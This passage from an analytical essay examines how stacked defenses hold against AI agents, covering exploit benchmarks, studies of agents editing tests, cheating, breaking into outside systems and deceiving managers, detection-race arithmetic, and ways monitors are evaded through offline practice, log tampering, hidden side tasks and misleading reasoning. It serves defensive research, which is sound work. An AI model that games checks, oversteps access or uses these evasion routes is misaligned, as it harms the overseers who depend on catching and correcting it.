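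ExploitBench also has results for later models, all with the defenses on. Forkast reports a score of 73.5% for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5. Penligent, a security company, quotes an OpenAI table that puts Claude Mythos 5 at 78%. These scores must include credit for partial progress, because GPT-5.5 hardly ever reached full control. Later models therefore got further up the ladder, but the scores don't show how many flaws they fully exploited.

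Forkast lists ExploitGym scores of 33.7% for GPT-5.6, with six hours per task, and 15.1% for GPT-5.5. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that score for a model specialized in security. These runs probably had the defenses off, since GPT-5.5's 15.1% is much closer to the 13% of all tasks it solved without defenses in the original study than to the 2% it solved with them. The newer scores therefore can't replace the May 2026 comparison with and without defenses, which covers models now several generations old.

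### Linux from outside and from inside

ExploitGym's agents started from a known flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran the model on fully defended systems where it had to find its own. Its results against the Linux kernel differed greatly depending on where the attack started.

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the kernel, including several that an attacker could trigger over a network. But after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses. It did much better at local exploits, which give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. It produced nearly a dozen that chained together two, three or sometimes four flaws.

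The defenses made the chains necessary. A single kernel flaw often lets an attacker either read memory or change it, and on a defended system neither is usually enough. The attacker needs one flaw to learn what randomization hides and another to use that information. An attacker who can already run a program on the machine can make many more kinds of request to the kernel than one on the network, and so probably has more places to look for the other flaw.

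One local exploit that combined two flaws took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000. Another took half a day and cost under $1,000. These prices cover only part of an attack, because both exploits started from flaws that were already public and patched. Both also needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so one more layer of defence would often have stopped them.

The model never produced a remote Linux exploit, so we can only guess what one would cost. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, another operating system, cost under $20,000. If the Linux scans cost about the same, 3,000 of them would have cost around $60,000. The defenses therefore probably raised the cost of a remote exploit for this model above that of a substantial search, but we don't know by how much.

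The cost of the whole OpenBSD search is a better guide to what an attacker would have to spend than the cost of a single successful run. The run that found the most serious flaw, which had been there for 27 years, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs that would be. The search also found several dozen other problems.

### A flaw that several defenses missed

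In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview did find a way to take full control remotely, through a 17-year-old flaw. It scanned hundreds of files over several hours and wrote the exploit without human help. Several standard defences exist to stop this familiar type of flaw, but none covered this case. The compiler adds a check for overwritten memory only to functions that hold certain kinds of data, and the flawed function held another kind. FreeBSD also doesn't randomize the location of its kernel.

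This was a joint gap, and nobody had to break any of the defences to get through it. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the flaw as harmless after reading the code, because they would have expected the compiler's check to be there. They discovered the check was missing when the model tried to write an exploit. A defender who counts the defences a system has on paper can also assume a check is there when it isn't.

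The remaining obstacle was that a request had to include an identifier with about four billion possible values, which gave 32 bits of protection against blind guessing. The model found that the server would reveal enough information to narrow these values down to a few guesses, which removed almost all of that protection.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues use these results to distinguish friction, which only makes an attack tedious, from hard barriers such as randomization or a rule that no part of memory can be both writable and executable. They still recommend hard barriers, but they expect friction to lose much of its value because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and people can run many copies of it.

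Adding tedious steps to an attack used to work as a defence because skilled people are scarce and get bored. If a step takes an expert two weeks, most attackers will choose another target. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that experts said would have taken them weeks. A defence that multiplies the work by ten still helps against such a model, but it multiplies a much smaller amount of work.

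Hard barriers can still be bypassed, though. The same report describes several exploits that got past kernel randomization, usually by using a second flaw. In one case the kernel exposed the hidden location by design. How much a hard barrier protects a system therefore depends on how difficult the second flaw is to find.

Finding and exploiting software flaws has been getting cheaper. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, one run of its security model confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in Linux that could give a local user more power than they should have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. At the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.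 Its predecessor GLM-5.1 had solved four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and none with the defenses on.

If an attacker can look for the flaws in a chain one at a time, the costs add instead of multiplying, and a barrier that requires one more flaw adds perhaps a thousand dollars. But the flaw has to be of the right type and in a place the attacker can reach. The failed remote attacks on Linux suggest that whether the attacker can reach the flaw can matter much more than the average cost of finding one. A hard barrier protects a system most when the attacker has few ways to interact with it.

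### Coding agents that were told not to cheat

Software defenses stop an agent without needing its cooperation, but companies also rely on written rules that an agent may be able to break. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents break such rules and what happens when researchers add more restrictions.

The researchers took ordinary programming tasks and altered the automated tests so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 when the correct answer was 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. An honest agent could never pass, so the share of tasks an agent passed was its cheating rate. Some tasks involved a single file and others a large existing codebase.

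GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on one set of codebase tasks and 2.9% of the time on the matching set of single-file tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing tests but still did what it was meant to prevent, by writing code that recognized a test and gave it the expected answer, or an object that claimed to be equal to whatever it was compared with.

The table shows how several restrictions changed the cheating rate on tasks whose tests contradicted one another.

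| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, single-file tasks | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | not reported |
| Stricter instructions, codebase tasks | 66% to 54% | not reported | 55% to 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human, codebase tasks | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller effect |

The stricter instructions told the agent to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, and not to tailor its code to the tests. They worked almost perfectly for GPT-5 on small tasks but made little difference on large ones. A company that tested these instructions only on small tasks would have badly overestimated how well they worked.

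The option to call for a human was more effective on the large tasks, at least for the OpenAI models. It gave the agent an acceptable way to finish a task that it couldn't complete honestly, in line with Arbital's advice to list approved strategies, but didn't make cheating any harder. It reduced performance on ordinary tasks by a relatively small amount.

The effectiveness of technical restrictions depended on how each model cheated. Making the tests read-only worked well on Opus 4.1, because Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests. It was less effective against GPT-5 and o3, which regularly used several methods. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for every model tested, but it also lowered performance on honest work. Letting agents see test results and try again raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%, averaged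 over all models.

### Do stronger models break more rules?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The way they measured cheating may have contributed to this pattern, because an agent counted as a cheat only if it passed, so failed attempts to cheat were not counted.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted attempts instead. For its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, an AI monitor read records of security tests in which models had to find a hidden string in a simulated network. Each test had rules about which systems the model could attack and how, and nobody had asked the models to cheat. The monitor flagged any run in which a model broke the rules.

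All five models tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. The differences between adjacent models in the table may be due to chance. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points. The true rates are probably higher for all five models, because the monitor missed some cases.

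A setup mistake made one model's task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. As in ImpossibleBench, there was no honest way to complete the task, but here the agent was more capable and the stakes were higher. AISI didn't test whether extra rules would have reduced any of these rates.

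Mythos Preview broke AISI's rules less often than any other model, but software defences also held it back the least. It tried to cheat about half as often as GPT-5.4 but produced 15 times as many exploits with the defences on. These figures come from different situations, but if they applied to the same one, Mythos Preview would get through about eight times as often as GPT-5.4. Risk can therefore grow even as the rate of rule-breaking falls.

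### Rules that leave no honest way to succeed

Other studies also found that agents break rules that keep them from reaching their goal. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents made business decisions in simulated economies while their targets became steadily more demanding. They complied as long as a lawful decision could meet the target. Once none could, seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the rules 90–100% of the time within a single phase. Agents in a comparison group with a fixed target never broke the rules.

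A company that measured these agents under easy targets would have found a pass rate of zero. That figure would have been correct for those conditions but useless for predicting the next phase. The agents didn't need a long search to start breaking the rule, because they had been able to break it all along.

Stronger wording helps to some extent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 worked as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. It traded on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strict prohibitions made this deception less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

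Stacking constraints can also produce new kinds of misbehavior. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) gave GPT-4o several constraints that it couldn't satisfy together, such as helping the user while withholding information. Each one may have ruled out some bad answers, but together they also ruled out the good ones. The model invented audits, system errors and other outside obstacles instead of naming the real restriction.

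Models can start to break prohibitions even without pressure or anything to gain. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models eight arbitrary rules about style and formatting. As the conversation grew longer, the models broke the prohibitions more often but kept following the rules that required them to do something. Most safety rules are prohibitions, so a stack of written rules may be weakest late in a long task.

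Finding a gap in written rules doesn't take a very capable model either. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two small open models as agents. Without being told to evade anything, they sometimes split a forbidden transfer into several smaller ones that the rules allowed. Models much weaker than those in the bottom half of the ExploitGym table, which could do nothing against software defenses, can still get round a badly worded rule.

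### What exploit tests can tell us about prohibitions

ExploitGym measures whether agents can carry out attacks when told to, while the rule-breaking studies measure whether agents given an ordinary goal choose to cheat. We therefore can't infer much from ExploitGym about how an agent will treat a rule it could easily break. Extra rules in a prompt also don't stack the way extra software defenses do, because the same model reads them all and decides what to do about them. A reason to disregard one rule may be a reason to disregard the rest. This would fit the sudden collapse in the business simulations, though that study didn't compare agents with different numbers of rules.

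A breach of a software defense is also easier to define and prove than a breach of a written rule. ExploitGym could define success exactly, as running code without permission, and use a secret string to prove it. A company that forbids an agent to harm other teams has no comparable test. Fixing a software flaw also stops the exploit that used it, whereas the effect of rewording a rule depends on how the model interprets the new wording. The improvement can be nearly total, as it was for GPT-5 on small tasks, or barely noticeable, as it was on large ones.

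Exploit tests become relevant again once a company enforces a rule with software. If the cloud-bill agent from earlier lost its permission to delete files or change backup settings, it would need to exploit a flaw in the permission system to do either. ExploitGym suggests that this change would stop most of the models in the table most of the time, but the strongest ones less often. It would not stop the agent from letting the security license lapse, because nobody anticipated that action and so no permission covers it.

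## Whether the search shows before it succeeds

The third step of the argument is that a search is easier to notice when it takes more attempts. The agents in ExploitGym could fail as often as their time allowed because nobody was watching for failed attempts, but somebody might be watching on a company's live systems. In the simplest case, the outcome depends on whether the searcher succeeds before anyone notices a failed attempt.

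### The odds in the race

As before, e is the chance that one try gets past the whole stack. Let d be the detection rate for a failed try, and assume for now that the first noticed failure ends the search. A try then succeeds with probability e, or it fails and somebody notices with probability (1 − e)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the searcher is back where it started. Unnoticed failures only make the race longer, so the chance that success comes first is

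e / (e + (1 − e)d)

Suppose that there are three independent 1% layers, as before, and that each try has a 1% chance of being detected. If the searcher has to pass all three layers in one try, e is one in a million, and the searcher succeeds before being detected about 0.01% of the time. Detection takes about 100 tries on average, whereas success would take a million. Even a searcher with unlimited money therefore gets only about 1/d tries on average before someone notices.

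If the searcher can solve one layer, keep that part and move on to the next, e is 1% for each of the three layers. The searcher then has about a 50% chance of solving each layer before it is detected, and about a 13% chance of solving all three. The table gives its chances for other detection rates.

| Detection rate per failure | All three layers in one go | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain in the long run | certain in the long run |
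| 0.01% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Layers protect less when a searcher can solve them separately, but monitoring restores some of the lost protection. A fourth layer with a 1% pass rate adds only 100 tries to such a search. If the detection rate d is 1%, though, that layer also halves the chance of getting through unnoticed. If d is 0.01%, it only lowers that chance from 97% to 96%. An extra layer therefore adds little protection here unless the detection rate is at least comparable to the layer's pass rate.

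The chance of success also never falls below e, however good the monitor is, because an alarm triggered by failed tries can't stop a first try that works.

Some searchers can come back after an alarm, for example by opening a new account. For them, the number of alarms per success is a more useful measure than the odds of succeeding before the first alarm. With d at 1%, a searcher that has to pass all three layers at once sets off about 10,000 alarms before it succeeds. A searcher that solves the layers one at a time, and remembers what worked, sets off about three.

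### Linking attempts and watching for near misses

Detection rates differ between layers, and a company can raise them where they matter most. An attempt that passes two layers and fails at the third is more suspicious than one that fails at the first, because harmless requests that look harmful seldom get that far by accident. Suppose the company detects 1% of failures at the first layer, 10% at the second and 50% at the third. A searcher who solves one layer at a time then gets through 0.09% of the time instead of 13%. The change hardly affects a blind searcher, since 99% of its tries stop at the first layer. The company can record which layer stopped each attempt while showing the user only a plain refusal.

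Attempts that look harmless one by one may also look suspicious together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that uses this to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A slight alteration to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can send pictures to an online classifier, but can't inspect it, finds such an alteration by sending thousands of similar versions and reading the labels. The monitor stored each account's recent pictures and measured how much each new picture differed from the 50 most similar ones. If the average difference was too small, it raised an alarm, and the service could close the account.

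Chen and colleagues ran two standard attacks against the monitor, and both succeeded every time. One averaged about 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms, and the other averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms, which is one alarm for every 51 queries in both cases. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applied the same monitor to a related attack, points out that this design can't raise alarms more often than that, because it needs 50 stored pictures before it can judge the next. The monitor therefore detected the attacks almost every time it had enough pictures to compare.

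The attacks succeeded because the attacker lost an account at each alarm but could continue the search. If each account requires a new phone number or credit card, 288 accounts may cost more than one mislabeled picture is worth. Attackers who knew about the monitor and disguised their queries did better, but the disguised attacks that worked still set off at least a hundred alarms on average. Heavier disguises made each answer less informative, so the attack needed more queries, which gave the monitor more to detect. Chen and colleagues devised these disguises themselves, though, so the hundred alarms reflect their own best efforts, and other attackers might set off fewer.

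The monitor kept a separate history for each account. Comparing traffic across accounts would let it connect one searcher's attempts under several names, but it could also flag strangers who send similar pictures. Designers had mostly picked the similarity threshold by hand, choosing whatever worked in tests. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of such monitors can detect at a given rate of false alarms, and examined how this trade-off affects an attack's progress.

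The UK AI Security Institute found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that an automated search against commercial filters set off many flags. Monitoring should therefore look across batches of traffic as well as at single conversations.

### A thousand alerts a day

Chen and colleagues set their monitor to flag 0.1% of harmless pictures and said that practical use might require a lower rate. At 0.1%, a company with a million harmless sessions a day would get 1,000 false alerts. If there were also ten real searches and the monitor caught nine, the staff would have 1,009 alerts to read, fewer than 1% of them real. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 21 people a full working day.

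If the staff can read only a tenth of the alerts, chosen at random, a monitor that flags 10% of failures effectively detects 1% of them. In the right-hand column of the table, this raises the searcher's chance from 0.08% to 13%.

Counting flags per account is one way to reduce the staff's workload. Suppose 10,000 accounts run 100 sessions a day each, and staff look at an account only once it has three flags. If false flags fall at random, the 1,000 alerts shrink to one or two accounts a day. A searcher whose failures each have a 5% chance of raising a flag will reach three flags within 100 tries about 88% of the time. Waiting for the third flag gives the searcher 60 tries on average, compared with 20 if staff act on the first. But false flags don't fall at random. A security researcher or a novelist writing about poisons may collect dozens, and the company has to investigate those flags or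 learn to ignore them.

AI agents make this harder because honest work also runs into constraints. A coding agent may routinely hit missing permissions, failed tests and blocked requests, so a failed attempt at cheating can look like ordinary clumsiness. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of a monitor that reads training records for reward hacking, where a model collects its reward without doing the task as intended. The monitor flagged about 90% of the tested hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. One hack it missed was an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way. The monitor classed it as inefficient tool use because the attempt didn't work.

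A record also cannot raise the detection rate until somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The company found the break-ins when it reviewed its transcripts, which it began doing after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. By then it was too late to interrupt them.

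Monitoring can be much quicker than that. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged, within 15 minutes, an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior. The agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs.

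But Rein warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them. Developers should therefore protect the systems that record and display an agent's behavior as carefully as any other critical security software, and treat everything the agent writes as untrusted. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had the same worry about compromise recording. An agent that can alter its own logs could bring d close to zero no matter how many times it failed.

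### Searches that leave nothing to notice

Offline search can't be detected until the searcher tries its result on the real constraints. For example, wrong guesses tried on a stolen password file never reach the server. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their monitor. An attacker can train a substitute classifier and use it to prepare an altered picture, which will often fool the original classifier too. By design, the monitor can't detect this, so they propose combining it with a separate defense against prepared pictures.

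In the race formula, practice on a copy raises e for the first real try. If practice raises e to 30%, the searcher wins 98% of the time when d is 1%, and still wins 30% of the time when d is 100%, meaning somebody notices every failure.

A company that uses a publicly available filter as one of its layers gives every searcher an exact copy to practice on. If two of the three 1% layers are public, only the third still produces failures that anyone can notice. For a searcher that can do the offline work, the chance of getting through unnoticed rises from 0.01% to about 50%. Publishing a filter also lets outsiders find and report its gaps, but the company shouldn't then count on that filter to expose a search.

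Anthropic's test of its training monitor gives some idea of how much access to a copy helps. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught, so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but all the hacks stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 rewrites and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

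Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor and they never get such feedback. That seems fair for a model in training, but 50 tries would be very few for an outsider with a copy of a monitor. The single-rewrite result also supports linking attempts, since the threshold depends on how often a hack would be flagged across many episodes, and a monitor can miss more than half of individual cases and still reveal that something is wrong.

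Detection also matters less once somebody has found a gap in a fixed rule, because whoever learns of it can succeed on the first try. The company therefore has to notice every search before it succeeds. Suppose a thousand searchers each have a 0.01% chance of success, and the alarms from one search don't help the company stop the others. The chance that at least one gets through is then about 10%. If they can solve the layers one at a time and each has a 13% chance, the chance that at least one of ten searchers succeeds is about three in four. The searchers could be criminals trading information, or copies of one agent that share their notes.

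### How much a model can plan without writing it down

An agent can also search by thinking, without acting. Most current models reason in writing before they act, and a monitor that reads this text, called the chain of thought, may catch a plan before the agent has tried anything. The model that found two ways round the airline's booking policy described its route in this text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They expected this monitoring to miss some misbehavior and warned that developers' choices could later make the reasoning less revealing.

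The computation a search requires could make it more visible even if it produces no failed attempts. A language model produces each token by sending its input through a fixed number of layers, known as a forward pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than fit into one pass has to continue through the text the model writes. If a stack is so intricate that finding its joint gap takes long reasoning, the agent may have to write some of that reasoning where a monitor can read it, but it might find a simple gap without writing anything.

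Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026 relied on this idea. The company had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and cited studies in which models left out unflattering facts that had influenced their answers. It defended the weaker claim that if the text doesn't mention a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it, because it would have to fit all of that reasoning into single forward passes.

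Several measurements supported this. Mythos Preview did better on software tasks when it could reason for longer. In mathematics, it could handle far longer problems with written reasoning than without. Anthropic also paraphrased the model's reasoning on math problems, which would have destroyed any message hidden in the exact wording. The model did as well as before, so it wasn't relying on hidden messages, at least in mathematics. It gained a little from meaningless filler text, which gives the network more passes to compute with. But those computations run in parallel and can't build on one another, so Anthropic considered them much less of a risk.

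This evidence has gaps. Anthropic had no broad measurements of which dangerous tasks the model can do without extended reasoning, and said that some, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need much. A technical error had also exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. That could have taught the model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had changed the model's behavior.

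A model might also reason in writing but leave out the part it is hiding. Anthropic calls this secret keeping and tests it with SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a second test of the same kind, which Anthropic thinks is closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview performed about the same as Claude Opus.

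A 3.8% chance of success is low for an agent that gets one try, but if nobody reacted to its failures, it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 tries. The risk therefore depends on whether the monitor's alarms lead anyone to stop the agent.

An agent could also improve its odds by waiting for a good opportunity. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt the secret task only if it was confident of success, the model attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on the other test, so this may have been a coincidence. If a model could reliably pick such opportunities, alarms on failed attempts would be of limited use, because most of its attempts would be promising.

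Other results were more reassuring. In a third test, an investigator tried to get a secret password out of each model over a long conversation. None of the recent models could reliably keep it, and Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's covert abilities were still low in absolute terms, and was therefore moderately confident that monitoring would work in most situations. It cautioned that a secret given in the prompt may be harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. It also noted that the model may have recognized the tests and done badly on purpose, though it thought this unlikely.

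### Whether newer models are harder to read

Anthropic's published judgments changed little over the summer. In July 2026, it wrote that the covert abilities it had observed in Claude Opus 5 did not reduce its confidence compared with earlier models. The first claim in the misalignment argument of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation listed is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review checks the argument but does not measure the models again.

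A model's written reasoning can mislead. In one incident this year, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic, the model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. A monitor that trusted the reasoning would have concluded that the model meant no harm, but could have seen the contradiction by comparing the reasoning with the model's surroundings. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

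The broader trend is toward less visibility. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in models it tested before release.

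Researchers can partly make up for this by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses one such measurement on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior tests, compared with 32% for Opus 5, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for not making clear how common this awareness is or how much it changes the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, tests could understate its covert abilities and tendencies in real use. Still, the readings show that monitors needn't rely on the written text alone.

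An added layer therefore makes planning more visible only if the search becomes more than the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that limit is changing. For the cloud-bill agent, getting around a well-built permission system would probably still take a lot of written reasoning and several failed attempts. Letting the security software's license lapse takes one short thought and no failed attempts. The lapse would appear in the logs, but as an ordinary saving, which is what the company had asked for.

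## What the extra time is worth

Detecting a search helps only if someone can stop it before it succeeds. The odds that detection comes first were calculated as if the first detected failure ended the search immediately. In practice, people have to read the alert, decide what it means and shut something down while the searcher keeps working. The fourth step of the argument is that stacked constraints leave people enough time to respond.

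### Delay counts only after an alarm

Designers of physical security add up the minutes of delay that barriers cause. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Purvis (2013) interviewed Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a well-known textbook on protecting buildings. One of her principles is that delay without detection is not effective. If nobody is watching, a burglar can take all night to get through a steel door.

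Suppose a burglar has to get through four barriers, which take one, two, three and four minutes, and guards arrive six minutes after an alarm.

| Barrier where the alarm goes off | Minutes of work left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Guards arrive with 4 minutes to spare |
| Second | 9 | Guards arrive with 3 minutes to spare |
| Third | 7 | Guards arrive with 1 minute to spare |
| Fourth | 4 | Guards arrive 2 minutes late |

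If the only alarm is on the fourth barrier, adding a five-minute barrier at the front lengthens the burglary from ten minutes to 15, but the guards still arrive two minutes late. Putting the same barrier after the alarm would give the guards nine minutes to arrive, which is enough. Moving the alarm to the third barrier would also give them enough time, without a new barrier.

Alarms sometimes fail and guards are sometimes slow, so engineers estimate the probability that guards will arrive before intruders finish. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), from the US weapons laboratory Sandia Laboratories, introduced a way to calculate this on a programmable calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For a single sensor, *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook, multiplies three probabilities: that the sensor detects the intruder, that its message reaches the guards,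 and that they then have enough time. For several sensors, the method adds up the results for the cases in which each sensor is the first to raise the alarm.

Suppose each barrier above has a sensor that works half the time, and every message gets through. If the times are exact, the guards succeed whenever at least one of the first three sensors works, which is 87.5% of the time, and the fourth sensor adds nothing. If the times instead vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 30%, an alarm at the third barrier, where the margin is one minute, brings the guards in time in only two-thirds of cases, and their overall success rate falls to 79%. *Path Analysis Subgroup* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, has students use EASI to find the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves enough time.

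Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) applied the same idea to computer networks. His condition is P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long detection takes and R is how long the response takes. In his main example, thieves smash a jeweler's window, the alarm goes off within a second, and the police take two minutes. The window gives no protection, so the thieves have 121 seconds to steal.

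Schwartau thought nobody could measure P for a network, so he advised setting it to zero. The attacker then has D + R to do damage. If detection takes ten seconds and the response takes nine minutes, the company has to ask how much harm somebody could do in nine minutes and ten seconds. Setting P to zero is too pessimistic for a stack that researchers have tested against a known kind of attacker. But it is about right for an attacker who has already found the joint gap on a private copy, because all the searching happened before any alarm could go off.

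### How many months a layer adds

Stacking can also delay harm by months while searchers wait for better models or cheaper computing. If the amount of search a given budget buys doubles every T months, a layer that multiplies the work by k delays success by T × log₂ k months. After that, the same budget gives the searcher the same chance of success as before the defender added the layer.

If the doubling time is four months, for example, a third layer with a 1% pass rate delays a blind searcher by about 27 months, because it multiplies the work by 100, or 6.6 doublings. The same layer delays a searcher who solves the layers in turn by only about two months, because it raises the work from 200 tries to 300, a bit more than half a doubling. A tenth layer would add another 27 months for the blind searcher but only 18 days for the other, who would need 1,000 tries instead of 900.

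Overlap between layers also shortens the delay. If two 1% layers have a correlation of 0.2, the second one adds about nine months of delay against blind search.

A change in how the searcher works can cancel years of delay. The three-layer stack takes a million tries on average if the searcher has to pass all three layers at once, and 300 if it can keep what works. At the assumed rate of growth, this difference amounts to nearly four years of delay. A model that learns to read error messages, or a defender who starts to publish them, could remove all of it in a day.

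### What current measurements suggest

Nobody has measured how fast search power grows, but three published trends are related to it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from March 2025, tracks how long human experts take to do the software tasks that models can complete with 50% success. That time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months toward the end of that period. But a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice as much search. The extra hours might be routine work, or they might include a step that no amount of trying would solve.

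The falling price of a given capability fits the formula better, because it shows how many more attempts the same money can buy. Epoch AI estimated, also in March 2025, that the price of matching a fixed test score had fallen by between nine and 900 times a year, depending on the test. The median was about 50 times a year, or one halving roughly every two months. However, the tests covered skills such as answering science questions and programming, not finding gaps in defenses.

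The third trend does concern attacks. Cheng and colleagues had models attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, in simulation and added up how much each model could have stolen. The total doubled every 1.1 months among Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 on. The updated test had only 12 contracts, so exploiting one contract that holds a lot of money can raise a model's total by half. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for $35 million, which was $15 million more than the next model. The total also depends on how much money each contract holds, which has little to do with how hard the contract is to break.

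The table converts each rate into the delay from a third 1% layer.

| Trend | Doubling time | Delay against blind search | Delay against solving in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 46 months | 4 months |
| Task length, most recent | 4 months | 27 months | 2 months |
| Price of a given test score, median | 2 months | 14 months | 5 weeks |
| Simulated theft from contracts | 0.7 months | 5 months | 12 days |

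The rates of AI improvement differ by a factor of ten, and so do the delays. But at every rate, a layer delays the blind searcher about eleven times as long as the searcher that can solve layers separately. A company deciding whether to add a layer therefore gains about as much from finding out whether searchers can solve its layers separately as from knowing how fast AI is improving.

Smooth trends can also hide jumps. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. That 90-fold increase from one model to the next is nearly enough to cancel the effect of a 1% layer. Opus 4.6 was probably just short of being able to write such exploits regularly, so a modest gain in ability greatly increased the count. A defender who had measured only Opus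 4.6 could not have known how close it was.

### How fast defenders repair

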